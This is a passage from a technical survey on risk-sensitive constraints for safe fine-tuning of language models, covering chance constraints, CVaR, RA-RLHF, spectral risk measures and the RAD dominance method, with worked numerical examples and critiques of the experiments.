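
During training, the multiplier for a chance constraint applies the same penalty to every response above the harm threshold. If two responses are both above the threshold and the more harmful one has a higher reward, perhaps because its dangerous instructions are more complete, the penalty does not change their relative odds. The optimal policy therefore tends to favor the violations with the highest reward, within the rate the constraint allows.

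*Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) favours limiting the frequency of overruns when the decision maker wants to set a tolerated rate, and limiting average severity when the harm grows with the size of the overrun. A chance constraint suits a rule that an output either breaks or doesn't, such as a ban on revealing a password. It loses most of the important information about dangerous instructions, which range from useless to fully workable, because it only counts whether each output crosses the harm threshold.

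A developer who trains with an upper bound may get a different result than the constraint as written would give. With $\tau = 5$, the most favourable slope for both models is $\beta = 0.2$, which turns the ramp into $0.2H$. Its average is 0.02 for each model, 20 times the allowance of 0.001, so both models fail the ramp constraint. The convex bound makes the constraint depend on severity again, but it also treats A and B alike, as the mean does.

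### Several thresholds

One possible reply is to set several harm thresholds and let outputs exceed the higher ones less often. Model A meets the limits below, but Model B does not.

| Harm above | Largest allowed share | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | none | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | none | 1 in 100,000 (too many) |

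This is closer to how people usually think about risk, since they tolerate frequent small mistakes but insist that disasters be very rare. Like a single threshold, it doesn't depend on the spacing between cost scores.

The three limits still don't restrict how harmful an output can be once it exceeds the highest threshold. A model that does a billion units of harm once in ten million outputs meets all three, yet its mean harm is 100 units per output. The strictest limits are the hardest to train on, because training batches almost never contain violations of them. Developers also need examples of very severe outputs to train the cost model to recognize where the top class begins.

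Setting a separate limit for each kind of harm requires deciding how to divide the total allowance. Nemirovski and Shapiro point out that if the individual allowances add up to $\alpha$, the chance of breaking any of the limits is at most $\alpha$. Their simplest suggestion is an equal split. With the 14 categories of harm that Safe RLHF's crowdworkers used and a total allowance of 0.1%, each category would get about 0.007%. An unequal split makes more sense if some categories are much worse than others. Dividing the allowance this way is stricter than necessary when one output falls into several categories, because the sum counts that output more than once.

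Taking the idea to its limit means using every threshold above $\tau$ at once. Adding up the probabilities of exceeding each of them gives the average amount by which outputs exceed $\tau$:

$$\int_\tau^\infty P(C > t)\,dt = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - \tau,\, 0)\big].$$

A limit on this quantity is called an integrated chance constraint. *ON Integrated Chance Constraints in ALM for Pension Funds* (2015) credits the idea to Haneveld and explains that it avoids the yes/no variables that an ordinary chance constraint needs for each scenario. *On convex problems in chance-constrained stochastic model predictive control* (Cinquemani, Agarwal and colleagues, 2009) gives conditions under which such constraints are convex when controlling a noisy system. The ramp bound is also an integrated chance constraint, since it limits the average excess over $\tau - 1/\beta$, which is zero in the settings of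 Entesari and Fazlyab.

A developer who tolerates harms up to 10 can set $\tau = 10$. Model A then has an average excess of zero and Model B has about 0.1, so a single limit of 0.01 accepts A and rejects B. Above the threshold, though, rarity still offsets severity, so a model that did 10 million units of harm once in a billion outputs would just meet the limit.

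## CVaR constraints on the average of the worst outputs

An integrated chance constraint limits the average excess over a threshold that the developer fixes in advance. CVaR is the average cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of outputs. When the developer sets a limit $d$ on CVaR, they fix $\alpha$ instead of the threshold, which moves to the cost at which that share begins.

### A threshold that finds the tail

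Computing CVaR from its definition means ranking the outputs and averaging the worst ones. This is awkward in training, because every update changes which outputs are the worst. Rockafellar and Uryasev replaced the ranking with a minimisation over a single number $\eta$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

Suppose a model has ten equally likely outputs. Six of them cost 0, and the others cost 1, 2, 4 and 10. With $\alpha$ at 20%, the tail consists of the two worst outputs, whose average cost is 7. The formula gives the same answer without ranking anything:

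| $\eta$ | Average excess over $\eta$ | $\eta$ + excess ÷ 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 7 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

Raising $\eta$ by a small step increases the first term by that step and lowers the second by the step times the share of outputs that cost more than $\eta$, divided by $\alpha$. The total therefore falls while that share is above 20% and rises once it is below. When $\eta$ is between 2 and 4, the share is exactly 20% and the total stays flat. The lowest minimising value, 2, is the value at risk (VaR), so the minimisation finds both the tail's edge and its average cost.

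A badly chosen $\eta$ can only overstate CVaR, so a model that passes with any $\eta$ really does meet the limit. Put differently, CVaR is at most $d$ exactly when some $\eta$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,\,0)\big] \le \alpha\,(d-\eta),$$

which is an integrated chance constraint with $\eta$ as its threshold.

### What a CVaR limit implies

A CVaR limit of $\tau$ implies the chance constraint with the same $\tau$ and $\alpha$. If more than a share $\alpha$ of outputs had a cost above $\tau$, the worst share $\alpha$ would consist entirely of such outputs, so their average would also be above $\tau$. The chance constraint doesn't imply the CVaR limit. For example, Model B easily meets a chance constraint that lets one output in a thousand exceed 5 units of harm, but its worst thousandth of outputs does 100 units of harm on average.

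When harm is never negative, a CVaR limit also bounds how often severe harm can occur, and the bound is tighter for more severe harm. If a share $p$ of outputs does at least $t$ units of harm, with $t$ above the limit $d$, those outputs contribute at least $pt/\alpha$ to CVaR, so $p$ can be at most $\alpha d/t$. With $\alpha$ at 0.1% and a limit of 50, at most one output in 200,000 can do 10,000 or more units of harm.

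CVaR is also a worst case over changes in how often each output occurs:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_w\Big\{\mathbb{E}[w\,C] \;:\; 0 \le w \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\; \mathbb{E}[w]=1\Big\}.$$

The weight $w$ multiplies an output's probability, and no weight may exceed $1/\alpha$. In the ten-output example, each output has a probability of 10%, and no probability may grow more than fivefold. The weights that give the highest mean cost raise the probabilities of the outputs with costs 4 and 10 to 50% each, for a mean of 7.

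CVaR is the highest mean cost that any permitted reweighting $w$ can produce. For any $\eta$, the reweighted mean equals $\eta + \mathbb{E}[w(C-\eta)]$. Replacing $w$ with its maximum wherever $C$ exceeds $\eta$, and dropping the outputs below $\eta$, cannot lower this value and gives Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression. Every reweighted mean is therefore at most CVaR, and putting the maximum weight on the worst share $\alpha$ reaches it.

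A CVaR limit also bounds the mean cost when the mix of prompts changes. Suppose CVaR is at most $d$ at $\alpha = 10\%$, with all prompts pooled. If a new population of users makes no prompt more than ten times as common as in $D$, the model's mean cost for those users is still at most $d$. The guarantee doesn't extend to prompts that never occur in $D$.

A drawback of a CVaR limit is that mixing two policies that meet it can give a policy that exceeds it, which cannot happen with a limit on the mean. Let $\alpha$ be 10% and the limit 1. One policy always has a cost of 1, and another has a cost of 10 once in 100 outputs and 0 otherwise. Both have a CVaR of 1. A system that tosses a coin to choose between them has a CVaR of 1.45, because its worst 10% consists of 0.5% of outputs at a cost of 10 and 9.5% at a cost of 1.

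Finance doesn't have this problem in the same form, because an investor who splits money between two portfolios averages their losses, whereas tossing a coin to choose between two policies gives the output of only one. For language models, the usual argument that a single multiplier $\lambda$ solves the whole problem therefore fails for CVaR itself. It still works for each fixed $\eta$, because the constraint then limits the mean of a modified cost. A developer could solve the problem for several values of $\eta$ and keep the best policy.

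A second problem is that safety compensation, where safe outputs offset unsafe ones, can still occur inside the tail. Suppose 4% of outputs have a cost score of 5, the rest have a score of −5, and $\alpha$ is 10%. The worst tenth then consists of the unsafe 4% and another 6% that are safe. Its average is −1, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one output in 25 is unsafe. The rectified cost fixes this by counting negative scores as zero, which raises the CVaR in the example to 2.

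### RA-RLHF and selection within a batch

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, applied CVaR to fine-tuning in a paper at NeurIPS 2024. They describe it as the first work to treat risk in this way in language generation. Their method, risk-averse RLHF (RA-RLHF), uses a single reward model, so the worst outputs are those with the lowest scores. One training step works as follows:

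1. The model completes a batch of 128 prompts, once each.
2. The reward model scores each completion, and the KL penalty comes off the score.
3. The algorithm keeps the $B_0$ completions with the lowest results and discards the others.
4. PPO updates the model on the completions that remain.

The number $B_0$ stays at 128 for the first 30 training steps, then falls linearly to $\alpha \times 128$. In the film-review task, $\alpha$ was 40% and training took 194 steps. $B_0$ reached its final value of 52 at step 185, so only the last ten steps used the stated tail fraction. In the Wikipedia-comment task, $\alpha$ was 20%, and the last 15 of 288 steps used the worst 26 completions.

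The gradual start gives the model more successes to learn from. When the model answers a difficult prompt well, that answer leaves the tail and the algorithm discards it, so few successes would remain if the model trained only on the tail from the beginning. Chaudhary and colleagues adapted the schedule from Greenberg and colleagues' (2022) work on risk-averse agents in general. They also started from a model that they had already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text.

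Each prompt gets only one completion per batch, so step 3 compares completions of different prompts. Insulting comments are much more likely than polite ones to produce toxic continuations, so the selected completions probably come mostly from insulting prompts. Late in training, RA-RLHF is therefore close to ordinary RLHF on whichever prompts currently produce the worst completions.

In the three tasks, the model has to finish a film review positively, continue a Wikipedia talk-page comment without toxicity, and continue a passage of web text without toxicity. Existing classifiers supply the reward. The table shows average scores for the hardest test prompts, where higher is better. The base model is GPT-2, with 117 million parameters.

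| Task | GPT-2 | RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Web text | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

RA-RLHF did best on all three tasks. Its lead was much larger than the variation between training seeds on the two toxicity tasks, but not on film reviews, where the standard deviations were 0.37 for RLHF and 0.51 for RA-RLHF.

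Chaudhary and colleagues chose the hard prompts by the prompts' own scores (−2.5 or below in the film-review task), then averaged the scores of all completions of those prompts. These averages are therefore not the CVaR of the model's outputs. If a polite prompt leads to a vile completion once in a thousand tries, that completion isn't counted, even though such rare failures motivate the method.

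The average over all prompts also improved. On film reviews, it rose from 1.01 under RLHF to 1.24 under RA-RLHF with the larger GPT-J (6 billion parameters). On web text, it rose from 4.29 to 4.58 with GPT-2. Each comparison used one seed. Lowering $\alpha$ from 40% to 20% on film reviews also raised the average from 1.57 to 1.76.

This is odd for a method that is supposed to give up some average performance for a better tail. If ordinary RLHF had already found the best average, concentrating on the tail could only have lowered it. Part of the gain probably comes from pushing the model further from where it started. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the model finds ordinary text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on film reviews, and Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the rise to more aggressive adjustments. Comparing both methods at the same distance from the reference model would show how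 much the tail selection contributes.

The completions also show that the classifier rewards positive words whether or not they fit the review. One prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and breaks off after "The acting". The RA-RLHF model continued with "was fantastic and I loved", which scored 0.69, while the RLHF model's less enthusiastic continuation scored −1.50.

### One policy for many tail fractions

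RA-RLHF needs a separate training run for every $\alpha$. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed a single policy that takes $\alpha$ as an input along with the prompt, so that a developer can choose how cautious it should be at the time of use. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y;\alpha)\big)\big], \qquad G = r(x,Y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(Y \mid x,\alpha)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y \mid x)}.$$

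The quantity $G$ is the reward after the KL penalty for that response. Low values are bad, so the formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev changes direction:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-G,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best threshold depends on both the prompt and $\alpha$, so Liu and colleagues train a small second network to predict it from $\alpha$ and an average of the prompt's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. In each training step, the policy generates 32 responses to each of eight prompts, and both networks learn from the results.

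The threshold moves in proportion to $1 - s/\alpha$, where $s$ is the share of responses at or below it. With $\alpha = 0.1$, if 5 of the 32 responses are at or below the threshold, this quantity is $1 - 0.156/0.1 = -0.56$ and the threshold falls. If only 2 are, it is 0.38 and the threshold rises. The threshold settles where a tenth of the responses are at or below it.

The policy update then weights each response by

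$$\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\max(\eta - G,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}\{G \le \eta\}.$$

With $\eta = 2$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, responses with $G = 3$ and $G = 5$ both get a weight of 2, while a response with $G = 1$ gets −8.5 and one with $G = 0$ gets −18.5. Adding the same constant to every weight doesn't change the average update, so only the differences between weights matter. Training therefore doesn't reward improving a response that is already above the threshold, and it pushes hardest against the responses furthest below. RA-RLHF uses the threshold only to select completions. Liu and colleagues found that their update did better than RA-RLHF in most cases when both methods trained for the same fixed $\alpha$.

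The policy responds to $\alpha$ through five sets of small changes to the model's attention weights, which a third network mixes according to $\alpha$. This adds about 1% to the main model's parameters and 8% to the training time. Stating $\alpha$ in the prompt worked less well, even after training.

Training used $\alpha$ values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and testing used the values in between. The policy generated 64 responses to each test prompt, and the score is the average reward of the worst ones, averaged over prompts. In the Safe-RLHF task, the reward is the negative of the cost given by a model from the same research line as Safe RLHF, so a score of 8 means a cost of −8. In the IMDB task, the reward is the probability that a classifier assigns to positive sentiment.

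| Policy | Safe-RLHF, worst 20% | Safe-RLHF, worst 80% | IMDB, worst 20% | IMDB, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RLHF, trained for the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| RA-RLHF, trained for the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| One policy for all $\alpha$ | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The single policy matched or slightly beat both specialists at these levels. It also came within 0.04 points of RA-RLHF policies trained for the exact tail fraction used in the Safe-RLHF test. A separate language model, Gemma-4-31B, rated the matched specialists safer in 52% to 56% of comparisons.

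The choice of $\alpha$ clearly mattered for the worst 20% of outputs. On IMDB, the order reversed for the worst 80%, as expected if caution about the tail makes outputs worse on average, but the difference of 0.10 is much smaller than the standard deviations of about 0.25. On Safe-RLHF, the policy trained for the worst 10% did better even on the worst 80%, where the policy trained for the worst 90% should have had the advantage. As with RA-RLHF, this suggests that some of these runs ended well short of the best policy for their own objective.

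The $\alpha$ given to the policy does control its behavior. Liu and colleagues varied only this input, always measuring the worst 20% of outputs, and the Safe-RLHF score fell from 8.55 at $\alpha = 0.16$ to 6.12 at $\alpha = 0.46$. In one example, someone asks how to make poison to kill a boss. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the response refuses and suggests seeking legal advice. At $\alpha = 0.8$, it also refuses, but adds that any attempt to make a lethal poison should be supervised by a licensed professional.

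The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a model a hundredth the size of Alpaca-7B. Liu and colleagues also report results for Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but these provide weak independent support. On Safe-RLHF, all 20 scores of the fixed-$\alpha$ RA-RLHF policies on Pythia-2.8B are exactly 0.05 above the corresponding scores on Pythia-70M, and all 20 on Llama are 0.11 or 0.12 above. The two Pythia models' scores also differ by a constant on the other two tasks. Separate training runs on different models would not normally produce such regular differences.

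The paper proves that the policy's shortfall at an $\alpha$ not used in training is at most $\varepsilon + 2Lh$, where $\varepsilon$ is its largest shortfall at the training values, $h$ is the spacing between those values, and $L$ is at least the full range of $G$ divided by the smallest $\alpha$. With a spacing of 0.2 and a smallest $\alpha$ of 0.1, $2Lh$ is at least four times the full range of $G$. No shortfall can exceed that range, so the bound is uninformative at these settings, and the evidence for $\alpha$ between the training values comes from the experiments.

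### Which tail the methods improve

Neither method has a limit $d$. Both make the tail as good as they can, and training ends when the steps run out, whether or not the result is acceptable. The Safe-RLHF task also has no separate reward for helpfulness, so a policy that refused every request could score very well. A constrained version would keep helpfulness as the objective and put a price on the tail:

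$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\Big(\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,\,0)\big] - d\Big).$$

Safe RLHF's training loop could do this by replacing each cost score $c$ with $\eta + \max(c-\eta,0)/\alpha$ and adding an update for $\eta$ like the one above.

Liu and colleagues compute CVaR separately for each prompt, so the worst-case reweighting can change how often the model gives each response to a prompt, but not how often users type each prompt. Their constraint therefore covers a limited change in how the developer samples from the model, such as raising the temperature to make unlikely tokens more probable, but not a change in the prompts themselves, as when a group of users share the ones that elicit unsafe responses.

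Averaging over prompts also lets safe prompts compensate for dangerous ones. Suppose the worst tenth of responses has an average cost of 8 for one prompt in 100 and −9 for every other prompt. The average over all prompts is then −8.83, which looks excellent. A stricter rule would limit CVaR on each prompt separately, so that no prompt could offset another, but the developer would then need enough responses to every prompt to estimate its tail.

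Averaging over prompts can hide grave harm in Model B. If its grave outputs all come from one prompt in 100,000 that always gets the harmful response, that prompt contributes 10,000 and every other prompt contributes zero. The average then equals the mean harm, 0.1, for every value of $\alpha$, so making $\alpha$ stricter has no effect.

Pooling outputs across prompts, as RA-RLHF does, avoids this dilution but concentrates on the hardest prompts. If a quarter of prompts regularly produce bad outputs, those outputs can fill the whole tail, and a moderately bad output on any other prompt doesn't count. The prompt-by-prompt version at least responds to the worst outputs on every prompt it samples.

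Finally, both methods rank outputs by reward after the KL penalty rather than by harm. Chaudhary and colleagues chose this so that a completion would count as risky if it strayed too far from normal language. But this ranking can put safe outputs in the tail instead of harmful ones. At $\beta = 0.2$, RA-RLHF's starting value, a safe completion that training has made about 22,000 times more probable loses 2 points. If its reward was 1.5, it now ranks below a toxic completion with a reward of 0 whose probability hasn't changed. A developer who wants to control harm should apply CVaR to the cost alone and keep the KL penalty outside it, as in the constrained version above.

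### When CVaR reduces to the mean

Even with a perfect measure of harm and all prompts pooled, we still have to choose $\alpha$. The CVaR of the two example models changes with $\alpha$ as follows.

| Tail fraction $\alpha$ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 10,000 |

At $\alpha = 1\%$, Model A's tail consists of exactly its harmful outputs, while Model B's also includes harmless ones, and both tails average 10. Their CVaRs differ only when $\alpha$ is below 1%, the frequency of Model A's failures. At $\alpha = 0.1\%$, Model A satisfies a CVaR limit of 50 and Model B violates it.

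The tie at larger values of $\alpha$ is a general result. Suppose harm is never negative and at most a share $\alpha$ of outputs does any harm at all. The worst share $\alpha$ then contains every harmful output, and harmless ones fill whatever space is left. Its total harm is the total harm of all outputs, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(H) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[H]}{\alpha} \qquad \text{whenever } P(H > 0) \le \alpha.$$

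The formula with $\eta$ gives the same result, because the best threshold in this case is zero. Requiring CVaR to be at most $d$ is then the same as requiring the mean to be at most $\alpha d$.

When harm is more common than $\alpha$, CVaR is at most $\mathbb{E}[H]/\alpha$, so a mean limit of $\alpha d$ is always at least as strict as a CVaR limit of $d$. The CVaR limit therefore tolerates more frequent minor harm, which lets the developer be strict about severe outputs without having to eliminate every output that wastes a user's time.

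CVaR averages costs within the tail, so a CVaR constraint can still allow a very harmful output if it is rare enough. The same is true of an integrated chance constraint for costs above its threshold. Spectral risk measures can put more weight on the worst outputs within the tail, but with CVaR the only way to reduce this effect is to choose a smaller $\alpha$.

Cost scores worsen the problem because they compress differences in severity. In the first section's example, A's harmful outputs score 3, B's score 8 and everything else scores 0. At $\alpha = 0.1\%$, the CVaR of the scores is 3 for A and 0.08 for B. B therefore appears almost 40 times safer, although its tail is ten times worse in actual harm. B has the higher CVaR on these scores only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.0027%.

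The experiments used tail fractions far above this range. Liu and colleagues trained with $\alpha$ no smaller than 10%, and the main RA-RLHF runs used 20% and 40%. Models A and B have identical CVaR at all of these values, so the results provide little evidence about failures as rare as B's. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing $\alpha$ is an unsolved problem and that they know of no generally accepted procedure in any field that uses CVaR. Energy researchers, for example, commonly try values from 10% down to 1%.

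Setting $\alpha$ to the frequency of B's failures would make training very slow to respond. With 256 responses per step, as in Liu and colleagues' main runs, a tail of 0.001% would contribute one response about every 390 steps, or about 26 over the whole run of 10,000 steps. The formula would multiply the shortfall of each by 100,000.

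## Stochastic dominance, spectral risk and token-by-token risk

A CVaR limit depends on the tail fraction $\alpha$, and nobody has a settled way to choose it. A developer can avoid choosing $\alpha$ by comparing the model's whole cost distribution with that of a reference model.

### Dominance over a reference

Suppose each of the policies below has five equally likely outputs, ranked from least to most costly.

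| Policy | Costs | Mean | Linear weights | Worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0, 1, 2, 4, 10 | 3.4 | 5.24 | 10 |
| Improved | 0, 0, 2, 3, 8 | 2.6 | 4.12 | 8 |
| Lopsided | 0, 0, 0, 0, 14 | 2.8 | 5.04 | 14 |

One policy first-order stochastically dominates another if its cost is no higher at any quantile. The improved policy dominates the reference because each number in its list is at most the corresponding number in the reference's list. The lopsided policy has a lower mean cost than the reference but does not dominate it, because its worst output has a cost of 14, compared with 10 for the reference.

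A policy that dominates the reference has no larger share of outputs above any threshold, so it does at least as well on every chance constraint. Its mean, maximum and CVaR at every $\alpha$ are also no higher. Many pairs of policies can't be ranked this way. Model B does less harm than Model A between the 99% and 99.999% quantiles but far more above that, so neither dominates the other. If A is the reference, B fails the test, and no one has to pick $\tau$ or $\alpha$ to show this.

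Second-order dominance is weaker and, for costs, requires only that CVaR be no higher than the reference's at any $\alpha$. A policy with costs 2, 2, 2, 3 and 8 passes, although its two mildest outputs are worse than the reference's. According to *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (2022), second-order dominance is closely linked to risk-averse choice. Fine-tuning needs an approximation because the number of extra variables in the standard exact method grows with the square of the number of possible outcomes, which means on the order of a million variables for 1,000 sampled costs.

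### Weighting the quantiles

A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of the cost quantiles:

$$\rho_w(C) = \int_0^1 w(q)\,Q(q)\,dq, \qquad \int_0^1 w(q)\,dq = 1.$$

The weights are never negative and never fall as $q$ rises, so a higher-cost output never gets less weight than a lower-cost one. The linear weighting $w(q) = 2q$ lies between the equal weights of the mean and the concentrated weights of CVaR. With five outputs, it assigns weights of 4%, 12%, 20%, 28% and 36% from lowest to highest cost, which produce the linear column in the table. Under this weighting, the lopsided policy is slightly better than the reference, but its average over the worst 20% of outputs is clearly worse.

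A steadily rising weighting barely distinguishes Model A from Model B. The power weighting, exponential weighting and 10% tail below use the settings from Chittepu and colleagues' experiments.

| Weighting | Weight at the very top | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (mean) | 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Linear | 2 | 0.199 | 0.200 |
| Power, $3q^2$ | 3 | 0.297 | 0.300 |
| Exponential, $3e^{3q}/(e^3-1)$ | 3.16 | 0.311 | 0.316 |
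| CVaR, worst 10% | 10 | 1 | 1 |

All of the harmful outputs of both models are in the top 1%, where these weights hardly change, so the measure is roughly the top weight multiplied by the mean harm, which is the same for both models. The measure would differ noticeably between them only if the weights rose steeply within that 1%.

### How RAD compares two distributions

In March 2026, Chittepu and colleagues proposed Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which replaces Safe RLHF's limit on the mean with a comparison of quantiles. Reward and the KL penalty stay in the objective as before. The constraint is

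$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q),\, 0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa.$$

The integral adds up the amounts by which the new policy's quantiles lie below the reference's, and $\kappa$ is the total improvement required. A training step works as follows:

1. The policy gives two responses to each prompt, and the cost model scores them. The algorithm pools the scores from all the processors to have more samples.
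2. It computes the costs at a fixed set of quantile levels for the policy, and compares them with the same quantiles for the reference model.
3. It adds up the positive gaps. The improved policy has gaps of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 2, which average 0.8.
4. It works out how this sum would change if each of the policy's quantiles moved slightly.
5. It turns these sensitivities into credit for individual responses. A response earns credit for each improved quantile whose cost is at least its own, on top of its reward.
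6. The multiplier $\lambda$, which scales this credit, rises while the total is below $\kappa$ and falls once it is above.

Step 4 uses optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. Moving a share of outputs from cost $x$ up to cost $y$ has a penalty of $y - x$ per unit, and moving down has none. Pairing the two lists in order from lowest to highest minimizes the total penalty, which then equals the sum of the positive gaps.

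The lowest-cost plan can change abruptly as a cost changes, which makes it hard to differentiate. RAD therefore adds a small bonus for spreading each output over several destinations. Sinkhorn's algorithm solves this smoothed problem by starting from a table of weights that favours low-cost moves, then rescaling the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to the right total. Each rescaling only multiplies or divides the weights, so software can differentiate the result.

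Because the constraint compares costs with those of a reference, it doesn't need a meaningful zero on the cost scale. Adding five to every cost score moves both lists equally and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Stretching the scale changes the gaps but not which policy dominates.

### The constraint ignores quantiles that get worse

RAD's constraint is much weaker than dominance. The lopsided policy has gaps of 0, 1, 2 and 4 on its first four outputs, and its increase from 10 to 14 on the last one counts as zero. Its average gap is 1.4, so it scores higher than the improved policy, even though only the improved policy dominates the reference.

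In a more extreme case, suppose the reference always has a cost of 1, and the new policy has a cost of 0 on 99% of outputs and 100 on the remaining 1%. The total improvement is 0.99, so the policy passes for any $\kappa$ up to 0.99, although its worst 1% of outputs have 100 times the reference's cost. If the cost of those outputs were 1,000 instead, the policy's mean cost would be ten times the reference's, but the total improvement would still be 0.99.

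Weighting the quantiles doesn't remove the problem. With all the weight on the worst 10%, the new policy still improves on nine tenths of that tail, so the improvements total 0.9 even though CVaR rises from 1 to 10. The deterioration would be detected only if the weighted tail were narrow enough to contain nothing else.

The theorem that Chittepu and colleagues prove does account for this. Let $G$ be the weighted sum of the improvements and $B$ the same sum for the quantiles that got worse. They show that

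$$\rho_w(C_{\text{ref}}) - \rho_w(C_\pi) = G - B,$$

so requiring $G \ge \kappa$ guarantees that the risk falls by at least $\kappa - B$. The full reduction of $\kappa$ is guaranteed only if $B$ is zero, a condition they state as "provided reverse violations vanish". In the example with costs of 0 and 100, $G$ and $B$ are both 0.99 with equal weights, and the theorem correctly promises no improvement.

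They also say that $B$ typically approaches zero near the end of training. That may well be true, because the credit in step 5 goes to responses with low costs. In the same example, a response with a cost of 0 gets credit for 99% of the quantiles and one with a cost of 100 gets none, so the update shifts probability away from the costly response. But a response with a cost of 2 would also get none, so the update doesn't discourage the more severe response more strongly. The gradient derivation in the appendices includes no added penalty for $B$, and the paper reports only the difference $G - B$ in its experiments.

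The identity also implies that any policy that lowers the mean cost by $\kappa$ has $G \ge \kappa$ with equal weights, because $B$ is never negative. Chittepu and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 10, and gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10 on the mean because the reference's mean cost was about zero. Every policy that meets that limit therefore also meets the unweighted RAD constraint, but some policies meet the RAD constraint and violate the limit, so the RAD constraint is looser.

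A developer could fix this by capping $B$ at a small tolerance. If every quantile has positive weight, $B = 0$ is equivalent to first-order dominance. The developer could instead constrain $G - B$, which limits the spectral risk itself.

### What RAD achieved

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on ordinary instructions, used the result as the reference, and trained it further with RAD or Safe RLHF. They ran each version with three random seeds. The safe share in the table was measured on BeaverTails test prompts using the cost model that guided training. The next column shows the drop in weighted risk relative to Safe RLHF, so positive numbers favour RAD. Its scale differs between rows, so only the sign and the size relative to the spread are meaningful. For HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged which model's response was less harmful.

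| Weighting | Safe responses | Drop in weighted risk | HarmBench wins / losses | Reward compared with Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – | – |
| Equal | 92% | 7.9 ± 11.2 | 38.0% / 39.8% | similar |
| VaR | 88% | −3.0 ± 10.9 | 39.6% / 31.8% | lower |
| CVaR | 97% | 56.6 ± 10.4 | 28.6% / 24.9% | lower |
| Linear | 94% | −0.5 ± 11.6 | 34.2% / 28.9% | lower |
| Wang | 96% | 27.9 ± 15.0 | 24.7% / 25.5% | similar |
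| Power | 96% | 9.5 ± 8.7 | 30.4% / 20.7% | similar |
| Exponential | 96% | 22.2 ± 10.0 | 28.0% / 19.9% | similar |

The Wang weighting comes from insurance pricing. VaR puts all its weight around one quantile, here the 90% level, so it isn't a spectral risk measure, but the algorithm can still use it.

With equal weights, RAD was no better than Safe RLHF, and the gains came from emphasising the tail. Four of the tail-weighted versions produced 96% or 97% safe responses, and three of those four scored about as high as Safe RLHF on the reward model's measure of helpfulness. The CVaR version is the best evidence that the weighting changed the shape of the cost distribution. Its tail was lower than Safe RLHF's, but its average cost was higher by 12.5 ± 2.8 on the table's scale, which is the expected trade-off.

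On HarmBench, the power and exponential versions had the clearest leads over Safe RLHF. For several other versions, the difference between wins and losses was smaller than the variation between seeds. All versions beat the reference model on at least 67% of prompts, and Safe RLHF did so on 68%.

RAD was also trained with REINFORCE, whereas the Safe RLHF baseline used PPO, so some of the difference may be due to the training algorithm rather than the constraint. Comparing RAD's versions with each other avoids that problem. The increase from 92% with equal weights to 97% with CVaR weights is encouraging, although the equal-weight figure varied by 5 points across seeds.

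Training with each weighting lowered the corresponding risk relative to the reference model, so by that measure none of the trained policies ended up like the lopsided one. Risk in a much smaller tail could still have increased, because the narrowest tail Chittepu and colleagues weighted was the worst 10%.

### A poor reference

Even true dominance guarantees only that the new policy is no worse than the reference. Chittepu and colleagues' reference model was safe on just 55% of the test prompts, so a policy that dominated it could still be unsafe on the other 45%. Requiring an improvement of $\kappa$ raises the standard but still allows safety compensation, because the policy can achieve the improvement by making safe responses score even lower.

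If the reference is Model B, a policy that does 9,999 units of harm once in 100,000 outputs dominates it. Dominance is therefore less useful for making an unsafe model acceptable than for checking that an update hasn't made an acceptable model worse.

### Applying a risk measure at every token

All the methods so far score whole responses. A nested risk measure instead works backwards through a response, applying a risk measure $\Phi$ to each choice of token. If $s$ is the prompt and the text so far, and $sa$ is the same text with token $a$ added, then

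$$V(s) = \Phi_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[V(sa)\big],$$

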